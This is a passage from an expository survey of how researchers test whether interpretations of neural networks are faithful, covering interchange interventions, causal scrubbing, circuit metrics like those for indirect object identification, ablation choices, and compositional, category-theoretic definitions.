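| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms score far above their baselines, while the other two score only about 10 points above theirs. Alpaca's errors limit how high the scores can go, since an algorithm that is always right will usually disagree with the network where the network is wrong. Scores can exceed this limit because a swap sometimes corrects an error, which is how the first algorithm could score above 85%.

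The transfer tests are stronger evidence than the scores. A rotation learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked as well for prices between 2.51 and 5.51. The map for both boundaries kept an IIA of 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". In a randomly initialised network of the same size, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. This fell to 0% on the same transfer tests.

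Wu and colleagues hold that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. A low IIA is harder to interpret, because the network may store the variable in a non-linear form that a rotation can't isolate, or researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm.

### Adding months in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might count around the circle, modulo 12. It could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

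They looked for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month at the last position of the prompt. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months gave the right answer over 95% of the time. Just after that block, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while the IIA for the resulting month reached 100%. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that block. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=" showed nearly the same pattern.

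The 100% result doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. Copying the subspace into another question about months would make the answer February whether it held 14 or "February". The researchers separated the two possibilities by copying activations from one task into another. When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is March. Copying from months produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February, about as reliably as the model answers such questions without intervention.

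Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Zeroing them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer left it at 86%. The neurons fall into clusters that track the sum modulo 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These moduli suit decimal numbers but not months. The study covers a single model and does not explain how that model converts 14 to February.

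Geiger and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in 2023. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their algorithm had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split that subspace into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace held the pair of words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same test failed for hierarchical equality, with an IIA of about 51%, so the subspace there seems to hold only whether the objects match.

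In both language models, the swapped subspace held other information besides the algorithm's variable. Swapping the subspace transferred that information too, but the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was still perfect.

### What an average leaves out

If a share α of the interventions agree, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm an approximate abstraction that holds "α on average". An IIA of 90% means that nine in ten of the tested swaps gave the algorithm's answer, but it does not show which ones failed.

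Suppose an interpretation is wrong about one input in twenty, and swaps fail whenever they involve such an input but otherwise succeed. Its score is then the share of pairs that avoid these inputs, which is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. An interpretation that is slightly unreliable everywhere could get the same score. Someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on unusual inputs needs to know which kind of interpretation they have.

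Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort inputs into groups, or buckets. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the algorithm's answer, then look for a large bucket in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. To check that the boundary between buckets is real, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

One test used GPT-2, a small language model, trained to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where each of the three is a comparison between two symbols. DAS found a site for the final answer with an IIA of 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether o1 AND o2 was true, probably because the site held only o3 rather than a noisy copy of the answer. When o1 AND o2 is false in both inputs, the answer equals o3, so copying o3 copies the answer. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time,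 a site that held exactly o3 would score 81%, close to the observed 78%.

Repeating the procedure on o1 AND o2 recovered the rest of the algorithm. The result was also evidence against the alternative algorithm (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which gives the same outputs.

In a second test, Gemma-2-2B read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about them. The proposed algorithm looks up the answer by the position of the statement. Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The good bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. When a classifier selected inputs by these positions, their IIA was 90%. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness for statements in the middle by inspecting each position.

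A third test shows that high scores inside a bucket can mislead. The variable was the language spoken in a city, and the map from a variant of DAS had an IIA of only 14% in Llama-3.1-8B. Sorting produced buckets of mostly English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. But copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score well in that bucket. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace fails to capture language in general. They also say their method needs a task and a candidate algorithm to start from, and they have tried it mostly on single-variable algorithms.

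Chang and colleagues guard against this kind of empty success by scoring pairs in which the swap changes the variable's value separately from pairs in which it doesn't. A swap with no effect scores well when the value stays the same but badly when it changes. In the hierarchical equality network, DAS scored above 99% on both sets.

### Localizing variables by optimal transport

*PLOT* mainly aims to reduce the computation needed for the search. DAS can test a location well, but it must train a new rotation for each one. For a multiple-choice task in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, a full DAS search took about 510 minutes.

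For many pairs of inputs, Chang and colleagues record how the algorithm's output changes when they swap each of its variables. They do the same for each candidate location in the network (a neuron, a group of directions or a whole layer). They then match variables to locations with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. One variable can match several locations, each with its own weight. They use a separate set of pairs to choose how many locations to keep and how strongly to intervene on them.

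On the multiple-choice task, this reached an average IIA of 86%, compared with 90% for the full DAS search. Using the matching only to choose a layer and then running DAS within it gave 87.5% in about 25 minutes. On hierarchical equality, matching single neurons took 4 seconds instead of 184 and reached 99.3%.

This last figure is surprising, since neuron-aligned maps reached at most 73% in the original study. The two studies differ in their networks, search and intervention. PLOT adds a weighted multiple of the difference between source and base to each neuron's value instead of copying the source's value, so a neuron can stop short of that value or go past it. Chang and colleagues also note that their method provides a way to intervene, not a map from the network's states to a variable's values. In their view, a high IIA supports the match on the pairs tested but doesn't by itself establish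 an abstraction.

### Statistical guarantees

An IIA also depends on which pairs the researchers happened to draw. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. The simplest 95% confidence interval for n independent swaps extends √(ln 40 / (2n)) on either side of the estimate. With 1,000 swaps and an IIA of 90%, the interval runs from about 86% to 94%. Narrowing it to one percentage point on either side takes more than 18,000 swaps.

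This interval is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. A researcher who watches the score and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the score. One type narrows faster when the results vary little, which makes the method practical. For one simplified version of a digit-recognition network, this type needed 64 swaps to show that the match was at least 90%, while the basic type needed 1,141.

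The same experiment shows how much the choice of interventions matters. The simplified network kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each of these had a 10% chance of being included in the swap, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, but they agreed only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. This difference is far larger than any sampling error. The two figures measure agreement under different interventions, so neither is the single correct score.

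Researchers may also want to focus on swaps they expect to fail. Asiaee's method allows this and reweights the results so that the estimate still applies to the original mix of interventions. Focusing on these swaps helps find failures, but in the digit-recognition example it roughly doubled the number of swaps needed to confirm a good match.

Asiaee states that the intervals address only how well a finite sample estimates the score. Whether the algorithm captures the network's causal structure is a separate problem. For Llama, even a very narrow interval around 100% for the resulting month would not have shown whether the subspace held February or the number 14.

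## Faithfulness as behaviour that survives resampling

Interchange interventions test whether a change inside the network has the effect that the algorithm predicts. An interpretation also implies that many changes should have no effect. Suppose a group of activations in a hierarchical equality network stands only for whether the first two objects match. Then its activations on (A, A, B, B) and on (C, C, D, E) should be interchangeable. If another group plays no part in the task, its activations could come from any input. On this view, an interpretation is a claim about what doesn't matter, and it is faithful if replacing everything that shouldn't matter leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

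A resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues built a general test from these ablations.

### How causal scrubbing works

The test starts from two graphs, one for the network and one for the algorithm. Each node is a computation, and an arrow runs from one computation to another that uses its result. A correspondence assigns each node of the algorithm its own node in the network, and the network must have an arrow between two assigned nodes wherever the algorithm has one between the originals. Network nodes without a counterpart count as irrelevant to the behaviour under study.

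The correspondence determines only which inputs should be interchangeable at each node. Unlike the maps π_X in causal abstraction, it has no rule for turning activations into the algorithm's values. Causal scrubbing therefore can't distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1) in a network with one intermediate unit, because two inputs give the same value of 2x exactly when they give the same value of x+1.

Redwood Research illustrates the procedure with a network that receives three numbers and answers "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. In the proposed interpretation, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the results with OR. A fourth node, C, also feeds into D but is irrelevant. One round of scrubbing could go like this:

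1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer, "true", for scoring.
2. For D, draw another input that gives D the same value in the algorithm. The input (8, 0, 4) qualifies, because 8 is greater than 3.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number being greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 2). For B, draw one whose second number is not greater than 3, such as (1, 2, 9). For C, draw any input.
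4. Go one level further down. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 6 and take A's other two numbers from a random input. Treat B the same way, keeping the 2.
5. Run the network on this mixture and compare its output with the answer from the first step.

If the interpretation is right, the output is still "true", although the network may have used nothing from (5, 6, 7). Researchers repeat the procedure many times and average the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. They then compute

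share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

where L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed network does as well as the original on average.

A wrong interpretation lowers the score. Suppose the network is always right, each of the first two numbers is greater than 3 half the time, independently, and the interpretation says that only the first number matters. When the first number is greater than 3, the scrubbed network correctly answers "true". When it isn't, the output depends on B, which comes from a random input, so the answer is right half the time. The overall accuracy is 75%. Shuffling the correct answers gives 62.5%, so, using accuracy in place of loss, the interpretation recovers (75 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or one third.

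### Scores on two small models

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The interpretation named three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and described what each one checks. It recovered 88% of the performance when it included a detailed account of how two of the heads work, 84% when it instead included one for the third, and 72% when it covered all three in detail. More detail permits more replacements, and the full version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

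The second test concerned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and help predict that the token that followed it will come next. In a two-layer model, the simple account of these heads recovered only 35%. Adding more pathways to the account, for example by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

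Within a few months, members of the research team had doubts about how to read scores such as 72% or 86%. A middling score could mean that an account was right except for small omissions or that it was basically wrong. In a review of the project, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper, calls the metric the most reasonable one available. But he describes the project's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability, and he doubts that anyone will find very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones. Another researcher replied that published accounts of modular arithmetic in tiny networks had held up quite well under the test.

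### Indirect object identification

Interpretability researchers more often test circuits, which are subsets of a network's components thought to carry out a task. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022). Its task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Anna and Paul reached the office, Paul handed a letter to". The model should continue with "Anna". A simple algorithm can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other.

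Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 144. One group of heads detects the repeated name, a second steers attention away from it, and a third, the Name Mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. The full model averages 3.56.

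Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. One is faithfulness, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model when every head outside the circuit is knocked out. They knocked heads out by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it retained 87% of the performance. The test left intact the layers between the attention layers, which the model needs for the task.

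A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the network does. Suppose a network runs two identical copies of a circuit and combines their answers with OR. Either copy alone reproduces the behaviour, but an explanation should mention both. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

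Completeness therefore requires the circuit C and the model M to stay similar under further damage. If F is the average logit difference, then

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without K. In the example with two copies, removing the first copy leaves nothing of the circuit but a working model. The IOI circuit did well when K was random or a whole group of heads. A search for the worst sets, however, found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original performance.

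Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect performance after some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, though some changed performance by only about 1%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) later found that two published circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the score of the right answer. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but random removals showed that it was less complete. A circuit can therefore score better on faithfulness while leaving out more of how the network works.

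More recent work often uses simpler definitions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), faithfulness is the share of performance that the circuit retains, on a scale where ablating everything scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Completeness is measured on the same scale, but with the circuit ablated instead of the rest of the model, so a perfect circuit scores 0. This measure still detects the missing copy, because the network would keep working without the first one. But it tests only one removal, and the largest gaps in the IOI circuit appeared only after a search over many.

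### How much the score depends on the ablation

Redwood Research prefers resampling to overwriting activations with zeros or averages, because an interpretation usually implies that the information in a component is irrelevant, not that the network would work without the component. Suppose a unit's value is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Its average is 0, a value that the unit never takes and that later layers may handle badly. Resampling keeps the value realistic and removes only its dependence on the current input.

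The choice of ablation method can change a circuit's score considerably. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test of the IOI circuit with different methods. Scores were lower with resampling than with averages, and lower when ablating at every position in the sentence than when ablating only at those outside the circuit. Ablating connections between heads, at the positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit.

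Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

They explain the sensitivity by arguing that the ablation partly defines the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. It has a connection that carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. The connection has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resampling, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic methods failed to recover the full circuit, but they had compared methods based on resampling with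 a reference circuit based on zero ablation. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was based on the same ablation as the methods.

Similarly, zero ablation of the IOI circuit tests for the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation holds that behaviour fixed and tests only the choice between names. Neither is the right test in general, so a score means little unless the researchers state what they replaced and with what.

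In some later studies, the choice of ablation changes the conclusion as well as the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. With resampling, the circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation and wasn't significant under mean ablation, so the paper attributes it to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. In the larger models, though, the circuits' shared core had almost no accuracy left under mean ablation, so the mean-ablation comparison is less informative for those models.

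*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that, under zero ablation, a comparison set of heads in a Llama model preserved accuracy better than the proposed circuit for several languages, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. High accuracy under ablation can result from redundancy or from ablating other heads that interfere with the task.

Other results are less sensitive to the ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had picked up a rule of adding one to every sum. Ablating a group of heads returned it to ordinary addition with all three ablation methods tested. A better analysis method can also reduce the sensitivity. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored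 between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement. The paper's conditional ranking scored at least 0.94 with all four replacements.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models whose weights are mostly zero and, unlike Redwood Research, favours mean ablation over resampling. It reports that copying activations from other inputs made good scores easier to reach but produced unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave more complete ones. Full causal scrubbing is a harder test than either, and even these models, designed to make circuits easy to find, don't generally pass it.

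### False interpretations that pass

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both replace activations with values from other inputs, but causal scrubbing makes only replacements that leave the algorithm's values unchanged, and then checks that performance hasn't changed either. Causal abstraction also allows replacements that change those values. In the hand-built equality network, copying B1 from (1, 0, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0, 0) changed the answer to "false", as the algorithm predicted. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because B1 differs between the two inputs.

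*A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* (Jenner et al., 2023) shows that causal scrubbing accepts an uninformative interpretation. If every node of the algorithm stores everything that reaches it, no two different inputs are interchangeable at any node, so no activations are replaced and the interpretation gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions reject this interpretation because an algorithm that only stores its input doesn't produce the network's answers.

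Errors can also cancel in causal scrubbing, because it compares averages. Suppose a network answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the scrubbed network also answers 80% correctly but gets a different 20% wrong. The interpretation recovers 100% of the performance, even though the two networks disagree on 40% of the questions. IIA counts every mismatch, so errors can't cancel.

Cancellation can also hide missing components. Two of the heads in the IOI circuit make the right answer less likely. If an interpretation leaves them out, scrubbing replaces their output with output from unrelated sentences, which may weaken this effect. The resulting gain can offset a loss from something else the interpretation omits. To expose such omissions, Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to an interpretation wherever it would change the score most.

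Causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary interchange intervention in one respect. If a node feeds two others, causal scrubbing treats it as two copies and can give each a different input, whereas an interchange intervention sends the same value to both destinations. The extra combinations of inputs can expose mistakes about which path carries which information. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the algorithm, so the full test is often impractical.

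Interchange interventions are also a stricter test when they change several variables at once. Jenner and colleagues describe a network that runs several copies of one computation and outputs the majority answer. An algorithm that gives the copies quite different jobs can pass every test that swaps a single variable, because the other copies outvote the one that changed. Swapping several variables together reveals the error, and so does causal scrubbing.

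Researchers usually compare only final outputs when they run either test. If a network always gives the same output, any algorithm with that output passes, whatever its intermediate steps. An algorithm for a network whose output varies can also pass with invented steps, as long as they never affect the output. The full definition of causal abstraction excludes such steps because it also compares intermediate values, but checking those requires an explicit map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

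## Faithfulness as a commuting diagram over parts

An interpretation with invented steps can pass any test that compares only final outputs. One remedy is to apply the commuting condition from the counter example to each part of the computation. To state this condition in general, researchers have borrowed from algebra and from category theory, which studies processes and how they combine.

### Maps that respect an operation

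The counter takes one number and returns one number, so the same map can be applied before and after the step. Addition takes two numbers and returns one, so the map has to work on a pair before the operation and on a single number after it. Erik Jenner's *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* gives a rule that covers both cases.

Suppose a map f keeps only the last digit of a whole number. Adding 17 and 25 gives 42, which f sends to 2. If we apply f first, we get 7 and 5, whose sum also ends in 2. Both orders give the same last digit for every pair, so we can find the last digit of a sum without knowing the other digits of either number.

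Let α be ordinary addition, and let β be addition that keeps only the last digit. Let F be the recipe that turns a set of states into the inputs that the operation needs. For addition, F(X) is the set of all pairs of elements of X, and F(f) applies f to both members of a pair. The condition is then

f∘α = β∘F(f)

where ∘ means "after". A set X with an operation α from F(X) to X is an algebra, and a map f that satisfies the equation is a morphism between two algebras. Jenner proposes that abstractions are morphisms of this kind.

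Whether a map commutes depends on the operation. A map that keeps only the sign of a number commutes with multiplication, since a positive number times a negative one is always negative. It does not commute with addition, because a positive number plus a negative one can have either sign, as in 5 + (−3) = 2 and 3 + (−5) = −2. Jenner's example, rounding real numbers to 11 digits before adding them, commutes only approximately. If we round to one decimal place instead, 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28 rounds to 0.3, while rounding first gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

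For a step-by-step process such as the counter, F changes nothing, and the condition becomes f∘α = β∘f. When a process has several possible next states, α maps X to F(X), whose elements are sets of states, making X a coalgebra. Suppose a counter at n can move to either n+1 or n+3. From 7 it can reach 8 or 10, both even, so the simpler description goes from "odd" to "even" and the diagram still commutes. Jenner also covers random processes, by replacing the sets with probability distributions, and image classification, where an abstraction must keep enough information to determine the image's label.

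Computer scientists already use coalgebras to define when two systems behave alike step by step, and Jenner says the idea is far from new. His main evidence for it is that many familiar abstractions fit it. He has no independent argument that this is the right formalism, and he doesn't claim that every commuting diagram describes an abstraction.

### Commuting abstractions that explain nothing

Jenner applies the same condition to programs and networks in his *Research agenda* of February 2023. He treats a computation as a set of memory states, a function that performs one step, and rules for reading inputs, stopping and producing outputs. An abstraction maps the memory states to simpler ones and has to commute with the step. In a network, the memory state could be the activations of the current layer, and a step would compute the activations of the next layer.

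This requires the steps to match one to one, which Jenner lists as a limitation. The hand-built equality network does not meet this requirement. Its second hidden layer has no counterpart in the three-gate algorithm, so two steps of the network correspond to one step of the algorithm.

He also names two useless abstractions that commute. One is the full computation itself, which leaves nothing out. The other maps every state to a single abstract state, as when every number becomes "a number". To exclude them, he requires the abstraction to be minimal under some measure of size or complexity and to help predict the aspects of the output that we care about. He suggests that these conditions might be enough, but admits that their vagueness hides much of the difficulty.

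The agenda left open whether there is always one smallest abstraction that commutes and keeps a given piece of information, and Jenner soon proved that there is. One abstraction is smaller than another if it contains less information, meaning that the other's values determine its own. In a system with finitely many states, we can find the smallest one by first grouping the states for which the information we want to keep is the same. Whenever two states in a group have successors in different groups, we separate them, and we repeat until no group needs splitting.

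A dial has positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. It moves forward one place at each step and returns from 3 to 0. To track whether the position is even, we need only two groups, even and odd. To track whether the dial is at 0, we start with 0 in one group and 1, 2 and 3 in another. Position 3 steps to 0 but 1 and 2 do not, so 3 needs its own group. Then 2 steps to 3 but 1 does not, so 1 and 2 must also be separated. The smallest abstraction that tracks whether the dial is at 0 therefore keeps all four positions separate. Jenner had expected something like this, since requiring the diagram to commute strictly may often lead back to the full computation.

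If we care only about the final output, the smallest abstraction can be useless in another way. It maps each intermediate state to the answer the network will produce from it, which for an equality network is "true" or "false". This answer stays the same from one layer to the next, so the abstract step does nothing and the diagram commutes. No abstraction that predicts the output can be smaller, because it must determine this answer.

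This abstraction commutes, is minimal in Jenner's sense and predicts the output perfectly, but nothing in it corresponds to B1 or B2. All the computation happens inside the map, so Jenner concluded that the map has to be simple.

### A model as wiring and meaning

The categorical approach begins by dividing the computation into parts. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) draws models as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry values between them. One example predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. A wire for the season leads to two boxes, one for the sprinkler and one for rainfall. Both feed a box that computes how wet the ground is, and a last box computes how slippery it is from how wet it is.

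The diagram shows only the model's wiring, or syntax. A working model also needs a set of values for each wire and a function for each box, which together are its semantics. The diagrams form a category, a collection of objects (here wires) with processes between them that can be chained together. The functions form another category, whose objects are sets of values. Tull and colleagues treat the assignment of sets to wires and functions to boxes as a functor, a map between categories that preserves chaining. This means the function for two boxes in a row is the first box's function followed by the second's.

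Category theorists use "faithful" in a different sense. They call a functor faithful if it never sends two different processes between the same two objects to the same result. Suppose we have boxes for "double", "add one" and "add two". The diagrams for 2x+2 and 2(x+1) are different but compute the same function, so the functor that sends each diagram to the function it computes is not faithful. An interpretation can be faithful in the sense used by interpretability researchers without being a faithful functor, and vice versa.

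Tull and colleagues attach human terms to a model in two ways. An abstract interpretation labels the wiring, for example by calling a wire "sprinkler". A concrete interpretation labels values and functions, so that 0 means "off" and 1 means "on". These labels depend on the wire as well as the value, because 0.5 might be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. The two interpretations have to agree wherever both apply to a wire or box. The human terms don't need to form a category, since most explanations lack that structure.

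Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adapt this scheme to trained networks. They write the condition as

I_S = I_C∘·

where I_S explains a box from its place in the wiring and I_C explains it from the function it computes. Suppose a researcher labels a box "checks whether the first two objects match" because of the wires that lead into it. If its function actually depends only on the first object, I_C gives a different label and the condition fails.

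Labels based only on behaviour have the opposite weakness, because they describe what a model does but not how it does it. To avoid this, the condition has to apply to the parts. Applied only to the whole diagram, it gives 2x+2 and 2(x+1) the same explanation, because they compute the same function. The difference between them appears only in the explanations of the separate boxes.

### Matching every part

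Agreement between labels is a weak requirement, because a researcher could label every box "a mathematical function", which would be true and consistent but uninformative. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a condition on how much the explanations must contain, and base it on an earlier definition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the stages of the explanation to correspond to places in the network. For each layer i, the explanation implies activations s_i. The closer these are to the network's own activations x_i on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, the higher the explanatory faithfulness.

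Gauderis and colleagues agree with the aim but doubt that layers are always the right parts. A computation can span several layers, and engineers can sometimes flatten several layers into one without changing the function. So they compare the boxes of a diagram, which don't have to match the layers.

Their condition, compositional faithfulness, requires someone who has only the explanation to be able to rebuild each part. A reconstruction I_C* turns explanations back into functions, and

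d(f, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

must hold for every box f that the interpretation explains. Here d measures the distance between two functions, and ε is the largest error the researcher will tolerate. Causal abstraction maps the network's states to the algorithm's values and can discard detail on the way. This condition also runs in the other direction and limits how much detail the explanation can lose.

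An explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its intermediate values. Consider a network with two boxes, where the first doubles the input and the second adds two. If a researcher explains it as adding one and then doubling, the explanation gives the right output for every input. But when the input is 3, the network's first box produces 6, while the explanation's first step produces 4.

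| Input | First box in the network | First box in the explanation | Network's output | Explanation's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The outputs always agree, so the error for the whole is 0. But the explanation of the first box is wrong by up to 3. The second box receives 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the network and returns 4, 6, 8 and 10. Doubling those inputs would give 4, 8, 12 and 16, an error of up to 6. If d is the largest error, the explanation fails for any tolerance below 6.

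This seems to settle whether the intermediate unit stands for 2x or x+1, which was undecided at the start, but only if the reconstruction takes "add one" literally. Suppose we rebuild the first box as "add one, then store the result s as 2s−2". It returns 2(x+1)−2, which is 2x, as in the network. If we rebuild the second box as "recover s from the stored value, then double it", it returns y+2 for any stored value y, which also matches the network. The freedom we had in choosing the map in causal abstraction is now a freedom in choosing the reconstruction.

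Taken literally, the definition allows even meaningless names, because it requires only that some reconstruction exists. If a researcher named the boxes "part 1" and "part 2", a reconstruction could look up each function by name, and the error would be 0. The label "a mathematical function" fails only when boxes with different functions share it. Excluding such names requires a vocabulary of terms that people already understand and a reconstruction that follows their ordinary meaning. Gauderis and colleagues intend the vocabulary to be human-interpretable, but they let the interpreter decide which terms qualify.

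They also state that matching every part guarantees a match for the whole. This is true when the parts match exactly, but small errors can grow. If the explanation of one box is off by 0.1 and the next box multiplies its input by 100, the output is off by 10 even when the explanation of the second box is perfect. A useful tolerance for each part therefore depends on how much the later parts amplify or shrink its error.

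### The shortest explanation that is faithful enough

Many explanations can satisfy the condition, including a full list of the network's weights. Gauderis and colleagues choose among them with the minimum description length principle, which measures an explanation by the number of bits needed to write it down. If D is the diagram, the cost of communicating what the network computes splits into two terms:

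L(D) = L(I_S(D)) + L(D | I_S(D))

The first term is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, instead of minimising the sum. They use an upper bound on the explanation's length because nobody can count the bits in a human explanation directly. The bound has three parts: the bits needed to write down the wiring, to write down the function in each box, and to translate those functions into human terms.

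The worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts connected | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour parts separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

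The last step removes a wire that carried information from the animal part to the colour part but had no effect on the colours. This saves 16 bits for the wire and 64 for its eight weights, and the result is easier to explain. Gauderis and colleagues call such a change a compressive refinement because it rearranges and shortens the diagram without changing what the model computes.

The ranking depends partly on how many bits are assigned to each box or wire. If each took 80 bits instead of 16, the single large box would be the shortest description, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. Removing the useless wire would still shorten the description, however many bits a wire takes.

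Shorter descriptions aren't always easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also connect understanding with compression, point out that a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by counting a refinement as an improvement only if the bits it saves on wiring and functions at least make up for any added difficulty in translating the new parts into human terms. They can calculate the savings, but the difficulty of translation depends on what the interpreter already knows.

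One way around this is to give shorter codes to structure that people tend to find easier, such as sparse connections. Compression then improves the explanation whenever code length ranks models by how hard they really are to translate. Whether trained networks have such structure is an empirical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that most of the important behaviour of these networks is understandable to people.

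Gauderis and colleagues also use the distinction between parts and wholes to compare existing methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that affect the output. They involve no internal diagram, so, like LIME, they can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. Transcoders replace blocks of neurons with sparser approximations, each of which has to match the block it replaces. This makes a claim about a block easy to locate, but it ties the explanation to the original division into blocks and so misses patterns that spread across several of them. Attribution graphs only have to match the network's overall behaviour, so they can capture such patterns, but a component of the original network may then correspond to nothing in the new diagram.

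### Parts and interventions

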